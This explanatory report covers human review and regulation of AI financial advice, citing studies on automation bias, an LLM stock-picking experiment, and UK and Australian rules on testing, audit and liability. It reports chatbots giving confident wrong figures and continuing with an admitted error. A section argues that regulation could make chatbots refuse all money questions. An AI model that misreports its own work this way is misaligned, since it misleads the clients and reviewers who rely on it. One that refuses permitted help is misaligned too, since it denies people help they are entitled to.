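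Some evidence supports Canada's approach, though. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had volunteers carry out a simulated flying task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Volunteers who expected to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer mistakes from trusting the aid. A representative whose registration is at stake may likewise check recommendations more carefully than an anonymous employee. A firm that pays reviewers per case would presumably not get this benefit, because it makes them accountable mainly for speed.

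### Whether people and AI do better together

A reviewer is useful only if he and the software together do better than the software alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested this in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. They compared the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together.

On average, people and AI working together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations, and appeared mainly in tasks where people had to make a decision. Tasks that involved creating something looked more promising. Adding the AI tended to help when people were better at the task, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better, apparently because people often overruled the AI when it was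 right.

This weakens the case for having an adviser review software that already chooses portfolios better than the adviser does. It is a weaker objection to a reviewer who learns something the software doesn't know, as a representative does by calling Maria and hearing about the house. An experiment that gives the person and the AI the same information can't measure the value of that call.

The meta-analysis covered experiments published up to the middle of 2023, so nearly all of them involved older AI than today's chatbots. A later trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024), found much the same with a language model. It randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases using their usual reference sources, either with or without GPT-4. The typical score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4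 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who were given it had access to better answers but mostly failed to use them.

The closest study in finance at first appears to support human review more strongly. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) of the CNMV, Spain's securities regulator, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity on the 35 shares in Spain's main stock index. At the start of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, each chatbot scored every share on how likely it was to beat the index. The researchers then calculated the return from buying the five highest-scoring shares and betting against the five lowest.

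They asked the chatbot for the scores in three ways. The simplest prompt let it choose the method. A structured prompt listed twelve measures, such as a share's price relative to the company's earnings, and set a weight for each. In the third version, a person checked each structured answer and used further prompts to correct wrong sums, old data and misunderstandings.

| Method | Average monthly return above the index | Shares correctly classified as beating or trailing the index |
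| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple prompt | 0.35% | 55.4% |
| Structured prompt | 2.24% | 57.9% |
| Structured prompt, then human review | 3.04% | 57.1% |

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk conclude that reliable performance requires both structured prompts and human oversight, but their experiment doesn't separate the two well enough to show this. About 70% of the improvement in returns came from the structured prompt, before any human review. The last step combined a person's corrections with additional prompts. The researchers didn't test whether the same number of automatic requests to check sources and arithmetic would have improved the chatbot as much, so no one can tell how much of the final 0.8 points came from human judgement.

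Most of that gain came from ChatGPT and Perplexity, and the proportion of shares classified correctly fell slightly after the review. Ten months is too short to distinguish skill from luck with much confidence, as Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk acknowledge. The researchers restricted the chatbots to earlier information, but the reviews sometimes continued after the first trading day of the month, so later news could have influenced the reviewers.

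The study is better evidence of what a reviewer has to look for. One chatbot used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a German company, instead of those of Amadeus, the Spanish travel-technology firm. Another gave every bank a score of 0.85 without analysing them individually. Some chatbots admitted a mistake and then continued to use the wrong figure. These errors appeared in fluent, confident prose, which the researchers call a "fluency trap". A reviewer who judges answers by how well they read will approve them, so reviewers have to check the figures against their sources.

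Such checks are also a poor substitute for assessing whether the advice suits the client. A reviewer could correct every number in a share analysis without asking whether the client should own shares. The chatbots in the study made fewer errors by the end of the ten months, which leaves fewer for this sort of reviewer to find.

### Who decides at UK firms

Most financial firms that use AI agents in the UK still report that people make the decisions, according to *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, a survey the Bank of England ran with the FCA and published on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that took part, 105 answered the full set of questions, including those on agents.

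DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of these 105 firms had deployed agents. A firm could report several kinds, so the percentages overlap:

| What the agents do | Firms reporting it |
| --- | --- |
| Support decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

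Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that in most deployments people both make and carry out decisions. The surveyed firms used agents mainly for office productivity and coding. No more than 9% used them, or expected to within a year, for sensitive activities such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. A fully autonomous investment agent would therefore be unusual among these firms, though the results cover only the firms that responded, not the whole sector.

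The 46% deserve more attention than the 2%, because an agent that acts within predefined rules may have no reviewer for the individual case, much like a robo-adviser that rebalances a portfolio. Where firms report that a person decides, the published figures don't show how often that person disagrees with the agent or how long the review takes, so a click on "approve" after five seconds counts as a human decision.

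Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) notes that firms commonly used human approval and pre-launch review, but that continuing monitoring was much less common. DIGIT reports that only around half of firms used ongoing monitoring, and around half used periodic review. While 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding of the systems they had built themselves, only 24% did so for systems from outside suppliers. Reviewers who don't know how a supplier's system fails will find it hard to know what to check.

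Some firms would like to rely less on case-by-case review. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants from banks and insurers said that AI agents challenge the idea of a "human-in-the-loop", a person who takes part in each decision. Several preferred to test and monitor the whole system and set limits on its results. These firms have a financial interest in needing fewer reviewers. Research on automation bias gives their view some support, but monitoring the whole system would still miss an individual case like Maria's.

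### What a reviewer needs

Time is the easiest condition to check. Ten minutes is enough to read a form with 12 answers but hardly enough to ring the client. An hour's conversation costs £75 more at the invented rate. If it raised the detection rate from 70% to 90%, it would save 0.2 × p × L, or £48 for a risky client with a 12% chance of an unsuitable recommendation and £2,000 at stake. For a client with the same risk and £10,000 at stake, it would save £240. A firm could therefore reserve long conversations for clients with a lot to lose, and use the time stamps on approvals to check whether reviewers are reading the other cases.

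The reviewer also needs information that didn't come from the software. He could talk to the client before he sees the recommendation, write down roughly how much risk he thinks she can afford, and then compare his estimate with the software's. His estimate is then less likely to be influenced by the recommendation. The firm also gets a record of what he learned from her, which it can use to improve the questionnaire.

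Authority to refuse means a reviewer can hold a recommendation without asking the person whose sales depend on it. A formal right isn't enough if the reviewer's manager expects him to clear 60 cases a day, or questions every refusal but never an approval. To guard against changes made on a hunch, the firm could let the reviewer stop any recommendation but require him to name a fact about the client before replacing it.

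Without feedback, the reviewer won't learn which of his doubts were justified, and people develop reliable intuition only when they find out promptly whether they were right. Most unsuitable recommendations take years to come to light, if they ever do. The firm can give him feedback sooner by planting recommendations it knows to be unsuitable among the real ones and telling him afterwards which he missed, while making sure that no planted recommendation reaches a client. If he catches 35 of 50, his detection rate is about 70%, give or take 13 percentage points. The firm can then use the measured rate as d in its escalation rule, and it will find out if the true figure is closer to 30%.

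## Who answers for the system: testing, supervision and compensation

In October 2026 the FCA warned financial firms not to rely too heavily on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. A firm that does should consider changing the model or how it is used, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq (2026).

Checks on the whole system can find faults that harm thousands of clients at once and can settle beforehand who will answer for them. They do less for a client whose case is unusual. An adviser who checked a decision could notice a problem, stop the decision and answer for the result, and each system-wide check restores some of that.

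| Check on the system | What it can restore | When it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing before release | Noticing, and stopping if a failed test blocks the release | Before any client gets the advice |
| Monitoring of client outcomes | Noticing, for groups of clients | After some clients have acted on the advice |
| Review of a sample of past advice | Noticing, and stopping if the firm then suspends the service | After the advice, perhaps before the loss |
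| Independent audit | Noticing what the firm's own staff missed or preferred to ignore | At intervals |
| Named responsible manager | Answering, and stopping if the manager can suspend the service | Throughout |
| Complaints and compensation | Answering | After the loss |

### Testing before release

*Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (2016), Regulatory Guide 255, sets out in detail what Australia's regulator, ASIC, expects of firms. They should document the purpose, scope and design of an algorithm, including any decision tree. They should have a plan for testing it, record the results and how they fixed any faults, and keep testing after launch. They should also control who can change the algorithm and keep records of all changes for seven years. If a client complains about advice she received five years ago, a firm that stored the old version can run her answers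 through it again.

For a robo-adviser with fixed rules, much of this is routine software engineering. The firm can keep a few hundred invented clients on file, each with the portfolio they should receive, and rerun them all after every change. If a client with Maria's two-year deadline used to get mostly cash and now gets mostly shares, the firm holds back the update.

Language models are harder to test because their answers vary. If a model gives an unsuitable recommendation in a proportion q of cases, the chance that n independent tests reveal at least one of them is

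1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the true failure rate q is 1%, 50 tests have only a 39% chance of revealing at least one failure, while 300 tests have a 95% chance. A firm that finds no failures in 300 tests can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. But a 1% failure rate among 100,000 clients would still affect 1,000 people. The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble the real clients.

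The FCA's October 2026 guidance on AI is less specific than ASIC's list. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA wants firms to test outcomes across different kinds of consumers and scenarios. One firm that used AI to reword its replies to complaints first tried the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. Other firms had assumed that their AI's output was clear without asking anyone.

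### What happens to clients afterwards

The Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules, also requires UK firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to check whether they are doing so. On 27 July 2026 the FCA published a review of how firms monitor these outcomes, which covered their overall strategy, their use of data and testing, and their governance and culture, according to CMS's *FCA Review* (2026). Smaller firms can use a short list of indicators if they can show how they find and deal with harm, as Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026) explains.

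Returns are a poor indicator of whether investment advice was suitable. If Maria's house deposit is mostly in shares and share prices rise by 20%, she makes money and has no reason to complain, although the advice was as unsuitable as it would have been in a crash. A firm that monitors only returns will therefore find its worst mistakes only after the market has fallen.

The firm would learn more from early withdrawals. Suppose 2,000 clients ticked "10 years or more" when asked how long they would invest, and 160 of them took all their money out within two years to buy a house. The firm would have good reason to think that people misread the question. It could reword the question and write to the other 1,840 clients to ask about their plans. Outcome monitoring can therefore catch some of the honest errors that escalation misses, though too late for some of the clients who made them.

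This gets harder when software acts continuously. Mills warned that an AI agent might make thousands of small decisions for a client, and that the client could lose money before knowing about it. A firm would then struggle to show that the client had understood or agreed to what the agent was doing.

### Reviewing past advice

ASIC expects a suitably qualified person to review a sample of the advice for compliance with the law but, unlike Canada, does not require anyone to approve each recommendation. The firm needs at least one person who understands the "rationale, risks and rules" behind the algorithm and at least one who can review the advice. These can be different people, and neither has to be able to read the code. A firm that buys its algorithm from another company remains responsible for the advice and still needs someone who understands the algorithm.

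The formula for testing also applies to samples of past recommendations. If 1% of recommendations were bad, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one bad one. But a reviewer who recognises only 70% of bad recommendations would have to check about 430 to have the same chance of finding one.

Finding one error is more useful when the advice comes from software than when it comes from a human adviser. An adviser who forgot to ask one client about her debts may have remembered to ask all the others. If a robo-adviser's rule ignored her debts, it ignored the debts of every client it was applied to, and the firm can search its records for those clients. ASIC also expects a firm to be able to suspend its advice when it finds an error that is likely to cause losses or break the law. Suspension protects new clients, but the firm still has to correct the portfolios it has already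 set up.

A firm may be unable to reproduce a language model's mistake, let alone find out who else received similar advice, because the bad answer may have been a one-off or the supplier may have since replaced the model. According to Mondaq, the FCA recommends that firms consider negotiating a right to advance notice of changes to a supplier's model. Notice gives a firm time to repeat its tests, and the firm could also record the old model's answers before the change.

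### Independent audit

People who built a system or profit from it are poorly placed to judge it. The FCA expects a firm's compliance, risk and internal audit staff to know enough about AI to challenge its use, and to have the authority to intervene. The Paypers reports that one firm went further and set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before launch. Others introduced AI tools before working out how to govern them. When problems arose at some of these firms, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge decisions.

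Systems from outside suppliers are the hardest to audit. In the Bank of England and FCA's 2026 survey, they made up 53% of the systems that firms considered highly material. Legal 500 reports that for these systems, 81% of firms relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts. A contract may help the firm recover money after a failure, but it doesn't show whether the advice is good, and the vendor has an interest in saying that it is.

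An auditor, regulator or consumer group can still check from outside whether a supplier's model responds to changes in a client's facts. But that check would not have uncovered Schwab's own analyses of its cash holdings, so an auditor also needs the right to read internal documents.

### A manager with a name

Human advisers in Australia must meet training and competence standards. These don't apply to software, because no individual gives the advice. ASIC partly addresses this by requiring the firm to have at least one responsible manager who meets the standards. That manager should be able to recognise bad advice, but may never see the advice Maria receives.

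In the UK, the Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals accountable for parts of a firm's business. The FCA approves each of them, and a formal statement sets out their responsibilities. They must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches of the rules in their area. The FCA's October guidance says it is good practice for these managers to take responsibility for the risks of AI from the design stage onwards. They must understand enough to challenge what they are told, but they don't have to be technical experts.

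Holding managers personally accountable gives them a strong reason to prevent mistakes, but it doesn't compensate clients. Suppose an update wrongly moves 500 cautious clients into risky portfolios. A manager who let the update go ahead without tests would struggle to show that she had taken reasonable steps. If she had insisted on tests, read the results and suspended the service at the first sign of trouble, she might face no penalty. In either case, the clients could have a good claim against the firm.

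Mills expects the regime to work well as long as people make the decisions. He is less sure it will work when systems act within set limits and people only monitor them, because a manager may be unable to show that she had meaningful control. Showing control is harder with a language model than with a robo-adviser, whose rules she can read. No firm that responded to Mills wanted to change the regime, though many wanted guidance on what counts as reasonable steps.

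The FCA has tried to help without making new rules. It wrote the October guidance, which includes 20 short case studies, after the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended examples of good and poor practice, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The lawyers on Mondaq call the UK's position "mid-Atlantic". It avoids detailed AI rules like those in the EU's AI Act, but is arguably less hands-off than the United States. The SEC withdrew its proposed rule on advice technology in 2025, so it still relies on existing law, as it did against Schwab. FINRA's 2026 proposals on suspected fraud would help brokers delay transactions, which is a different problem from checking an algorithm.

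General duties let a firm match its checks to the risk, but they also let it persuade itself that it has done enough. An examiner can more easily check whether a firm has followed a list like ASIC's, though a firm could complete every item with badly chosen test cases.

### Paying for a mistake that hits everyone

Australian firms must have arrangements to compensate clients for losses caused by a breach of the firm's duties. This is usually professional indemnity insurance, which covers claims over bad professional work. ASIC tells firms to consider how much one flawed algorithm could cost and how their insurer would count the claims.

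How the insurer counts claims can greatly change how much it pays. Suppose a faulty rule costs 2,000 clients $3,000 each, or $6 million in total, and the firm's policy pays up to $2 million per claim and $10 million a year. If the insurer treats the losses as a single claim because they have one cause, it pays $2 million and the firm has to find the other $4 million. If it treats them as 2,000 claims, it pays the full $6 million. But if the policy also makes the firm bear the first $5,000 of every claim, the insurer pays nothing on 2,000 claims of $3,000, and the firm is better off with a single claim.

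ASIC advises firms to review their insurance cover at least once a year and either renegotiate it or keep enough money to fill the gaps. It also suggests tracking client numbers every month, because a growing firm may need more cover even if its software hasn't changed.

### One bad recommendation, two routes

Nadia, an invented client in the UK, has £40,000 for a house she plans to buy in two years. She tells an automated service this, and it recommends putting 90% of the money into shares. She follows the recommendation. Share prices fall by 30% within a year, leaving her with £29,200.

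Suppose first that the service was an authorised robo-adviser. Nadia complains to the firm, which has her answers on file and must explain why it recommended so much risk. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA considers the firm and its senior managers responsible for the system, even if another company built it. The firm also has to correct the fault and should look for other clients it has harmed.

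If the firm rejects her complaint, Nadia can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. One way to measure her loss is to compare what she has with what a suitable recommendation would have left her. In a savings account paying 3%, she would have had £41,200 after a year, so she has lost £12,000. Her case would be weaker if she had typed "20 years" by mistake. The firm would then probably argue that it had relied on her answer, and the dispute would be about whether the firm should have noticed the error.

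Suppose instead that Nadia got the same recommendation from a general-purpose chatbot and chose to buy the funds through an investment app that gave no advice and only carried out her order. She can ask the chatbot why it recommended shares, but it will write a new explanation, which may not match what produced the original answer. The developer may improve its next model, but under the FCA's current position, no financial rule requires the developer to look for other users who received the same advice.

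She can't take the developer to the Ombudsman. She can't sue the chatbot either, because AI systems have no legal personality. In *When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser*, the law firm Hassans (2026) concludes that "for most purposes nobody is answerable" for such advice. Consumer law might help her in some cases, as Mills points out, but the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, found in 2025 that it can work better for AI in some contexts than in others.

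| | Authorised robo-adviser | General-purpose chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must explain the advice | The firm | Nobody, under financial rules |
| Who must correct the fault | The firm, under its senior managers | Nobody, under financial rules |
| Who pays if the advice was unsuitable | The firm, if it accepts the complaint or loses at the Ombudsman | Nadia, unless she wins under consumer law or in court |

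A chatbot on a regulated firm's own website belongs in the first column. International Business Times' *AI Safety for Business* describes a Canadian case outside finance that followed similar reasoning. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking, and the airline refused to pay. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what the chatbot had told him.

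The ruling bound only the two parties, and it would help Nadia less than it helped Air Canada's customer. The airline had misdescribed its own discount to him, whereas the developer of a general-purpose chatbot has given an opinion on funds that other companies sell.

### Why chatbots are outside the perimeter

UK financial regulation depends on what a business does, whatever technology it uses. A firm needs FCA authorisation if it carries out a specified activity "by way of business", meaning continuously and for commercial purposes. The Treasury specifies these activities, and the FCA can recommend changes.

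Australia has a similar boundary, and ASIC gives examples of where it falls. A website that lists the features of financial products without recommending any needs no licence. An app that recommends a few model portfolios to everyone needs one, because it gives general advice. A service that asks about a client's finances and then recommends a portfolio gives personal advice, so it has further duties to the client. A chatbot can do all three in one conversation, for example by explaining what a fund is, listing some popular ones, and then telling the user which to buy.

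In the review that the FCA published on 6 July 2026, Mills examined this problem by assessing how well existing rules would cope as AI took on more of the work. He expected the rules on senior managers to come under real strain only once AI was acting on its own within limits. The perimeter, which sets out which activities the FCA regulates, would come under strain much earlier, as soon as AI recommended and a person decided. Chatbots already make such recommendations, while regulated firms face restrictions on giving similar help. Since April 2026, these firms have been able to offer "targeted support", which means suggestions for groups of people in similar circumstances, but a chatbot can tailor its answer to one person.

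Mills nevertheless did not propose extending the perimeter immediately. He considered the activity-based approach broadly sound and had seen no technology company trying to make financial services its core business. He wanted any intervention to depend on evidence of harm to consumers, distorted competition or firms exploiting the gap. Guidance might also clear up some of the uncertainty without a new law.

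He therefore recommended that the FCA consider a further review within three to six months (between early October 2026 and early January 2027). It would examine how people use chatbots for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what harm results. It would also address legal questions, such as when a conversation becomes advice and whether a chatbot's developer gives that advice by way of business. The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to change the regulatory perimeter, or leave things as they are. On 4 November, Hassans still described the review as something to watch for.

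### The FCA's answer so far

Before any such review appeared, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the Treasury Committee on 13 October that the priority was to make full use of existing powers. According to Legal 500, he accepted that the regulatory perimeter might eventually have to move, but regarded this as a question for society and Parliament that the FCA could not settle alone.

Six days later the FCA published *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026), a speech by Jessica Rusu, its chief data officer. COVER's *AI blurring the line between regulated and unregulated financial advice* quotes her as saying that the answer was "to make the existing boundary clearer", not simply to expand the FCA's remit. Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports that on 22 October Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of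 consumer investments, confirmed that the regulator would not advocate legislative change.

Rusu also cited the FCA survey's finding that only 40% of people know they have no recourse if a chatbot's advice goes wrong. COVER applies this figure to people who use AI for advice, but it describes consumers in general.

To reach those who don't know, the FCA has called on AI companies to add "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers". It is unclear whether the FCA might later require them. A disclaimer could prompt Nadia to get a second opinion before she invests. If she invests anyway, she will do so knowing that she still has no protection.

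Some lawyers doubt that the boundary is where the FCA puts it. In an opinion piece for Professional Adviser, Gareth Fatchett of FS Legal Solicitors argued that the FCA's position deserves serious scrutiny (Fatchett, 2026, *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*). Rathi's evidence, as Legal 500 reports it, gives this objection some force, because he explained that tools are outside regulation when they give general information rather than an individual recommendation. A chatbot that asks for Nadia's age, income and plans and then tells her what to buy seems to have made an individual recommendation. The FCA's case would then have to rest on something else, such as whether the developer gives advice by way of business, which Hassans considers an open question.

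### Whether regulation would make chatbots refuse

The argument for extending regulation is that Nadia received the same advice and suffered the same loss on both routes, but has a remedy on only one, and probably didn't know that when she chose. Mills adds that, as chatbots develop paid placement, referral fees and subscription tiers, services much like regulated ones could become established before the rules cover them.

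Regulated firms also say the present arrangement is unfair to them. In International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, a trade body for wealth managers and advisers, called for "a level playing field". The complaint may still be valid even though her members would benefit if their new competitors had to bear the same costs.

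Hassans argues that bringing every general-purpose model inside the regulatory perimeter would be unworkable and would most likely lead chatbots to refuse all questions about money. The people who rely on chatbots most are those who could never have paid an adviser, so they would lose the most.

Requiring a developer to compensate everyone who loses money could make it withdraw a service that benefits users overall. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations about money. In 9,900 of them it leaves the user £50 better off, and in the other 100 it costs the user £2,000. Users gain £495,000 and lose £200,000, so as a group they are £295,000 better off. If the developer earns 10p per conversation, it makes £1,000 but would owe £200,000 in compensation. It would have to charge £20 per conversation or refuse to answer, unless it could eliminate nearly all the harmful advice. Regulated advisers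 avoid this problem by charging a fee, which is also why many people don't use them.

Hassans offers no evidence of how developers would respond, and refusing everything is only one possibility. A chatbot could still explain what a fund is without saying which one to buy. Even without liability, the chatbots in Powdthavee's fraud experiment declined to endorse sound investments more than half the time.

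The example also assumes that the developer must pay for every loss. A regulated adviser has to pay only if the advice was unsuitable or broke some other rule, not whenever the market falls. If only 30 of the 100 losses resulted from such a failure, for instance because the chatbot never asked when the user would need the money, the bill would drop to £60,000, or £6 per conversation. That is still far more than 10p, but the developer could reduce it inexpensively by making the chatbot ask that question.

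Hassans also rejects leaving things as they are, and asks whether a regulator could grant permission for a narrow set of products or customers and widen it as evidence grows. A chatbot might begin with permission to recommend emergency savings and paying off expensive debt, where good answers are easier to define than for a portfolio. The UK also has a Designated Activities Regime, which allows rules for particular activities without requiring full authorisation. Such rules could perhaps require developers to disclose paid placements or keep records of recommendations. Mills suggested that the FCA consider asking for direct powers under this regime.

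### When the chatbot places the order

The FCA is stricter about AI agents that act on their advice. In a November 2026 statement, it expressed most concern about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. The Paypers reports that calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation, and that the FCA will intervene if necessary. A developer whose chatbot is outside the perimeter today could therefore fall inside it once the chatbot can buy funds for Nadia.

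On 30 October, four UK regulators, including the FCA and the Competition and Markets Authority, issued a joint statement on personal AI agents. According to Legal 500, they agreed that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. This principle is simple to apply when one firm provides the whole service. But if Nadia's agent comes from one company, runs on another's model and places orders with a broker, each may blame the others when the agent buys the wrong fund.

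The FCA wants brokers and other regulated firms to prepare for such customers by working out how to recognise an agent, what the client has allowed it to do, how she can get help if something goes wrong, and what liabilities they take on by accepting the agent's instructions. The FCA also plans to develop a "trusted framework" with industry, other regulators and AI companies, covering agents' identity, authority and accountability. Until the framework exists, a broker that receives an order from Nadia's agent may have no standard way to check that she authorised it.
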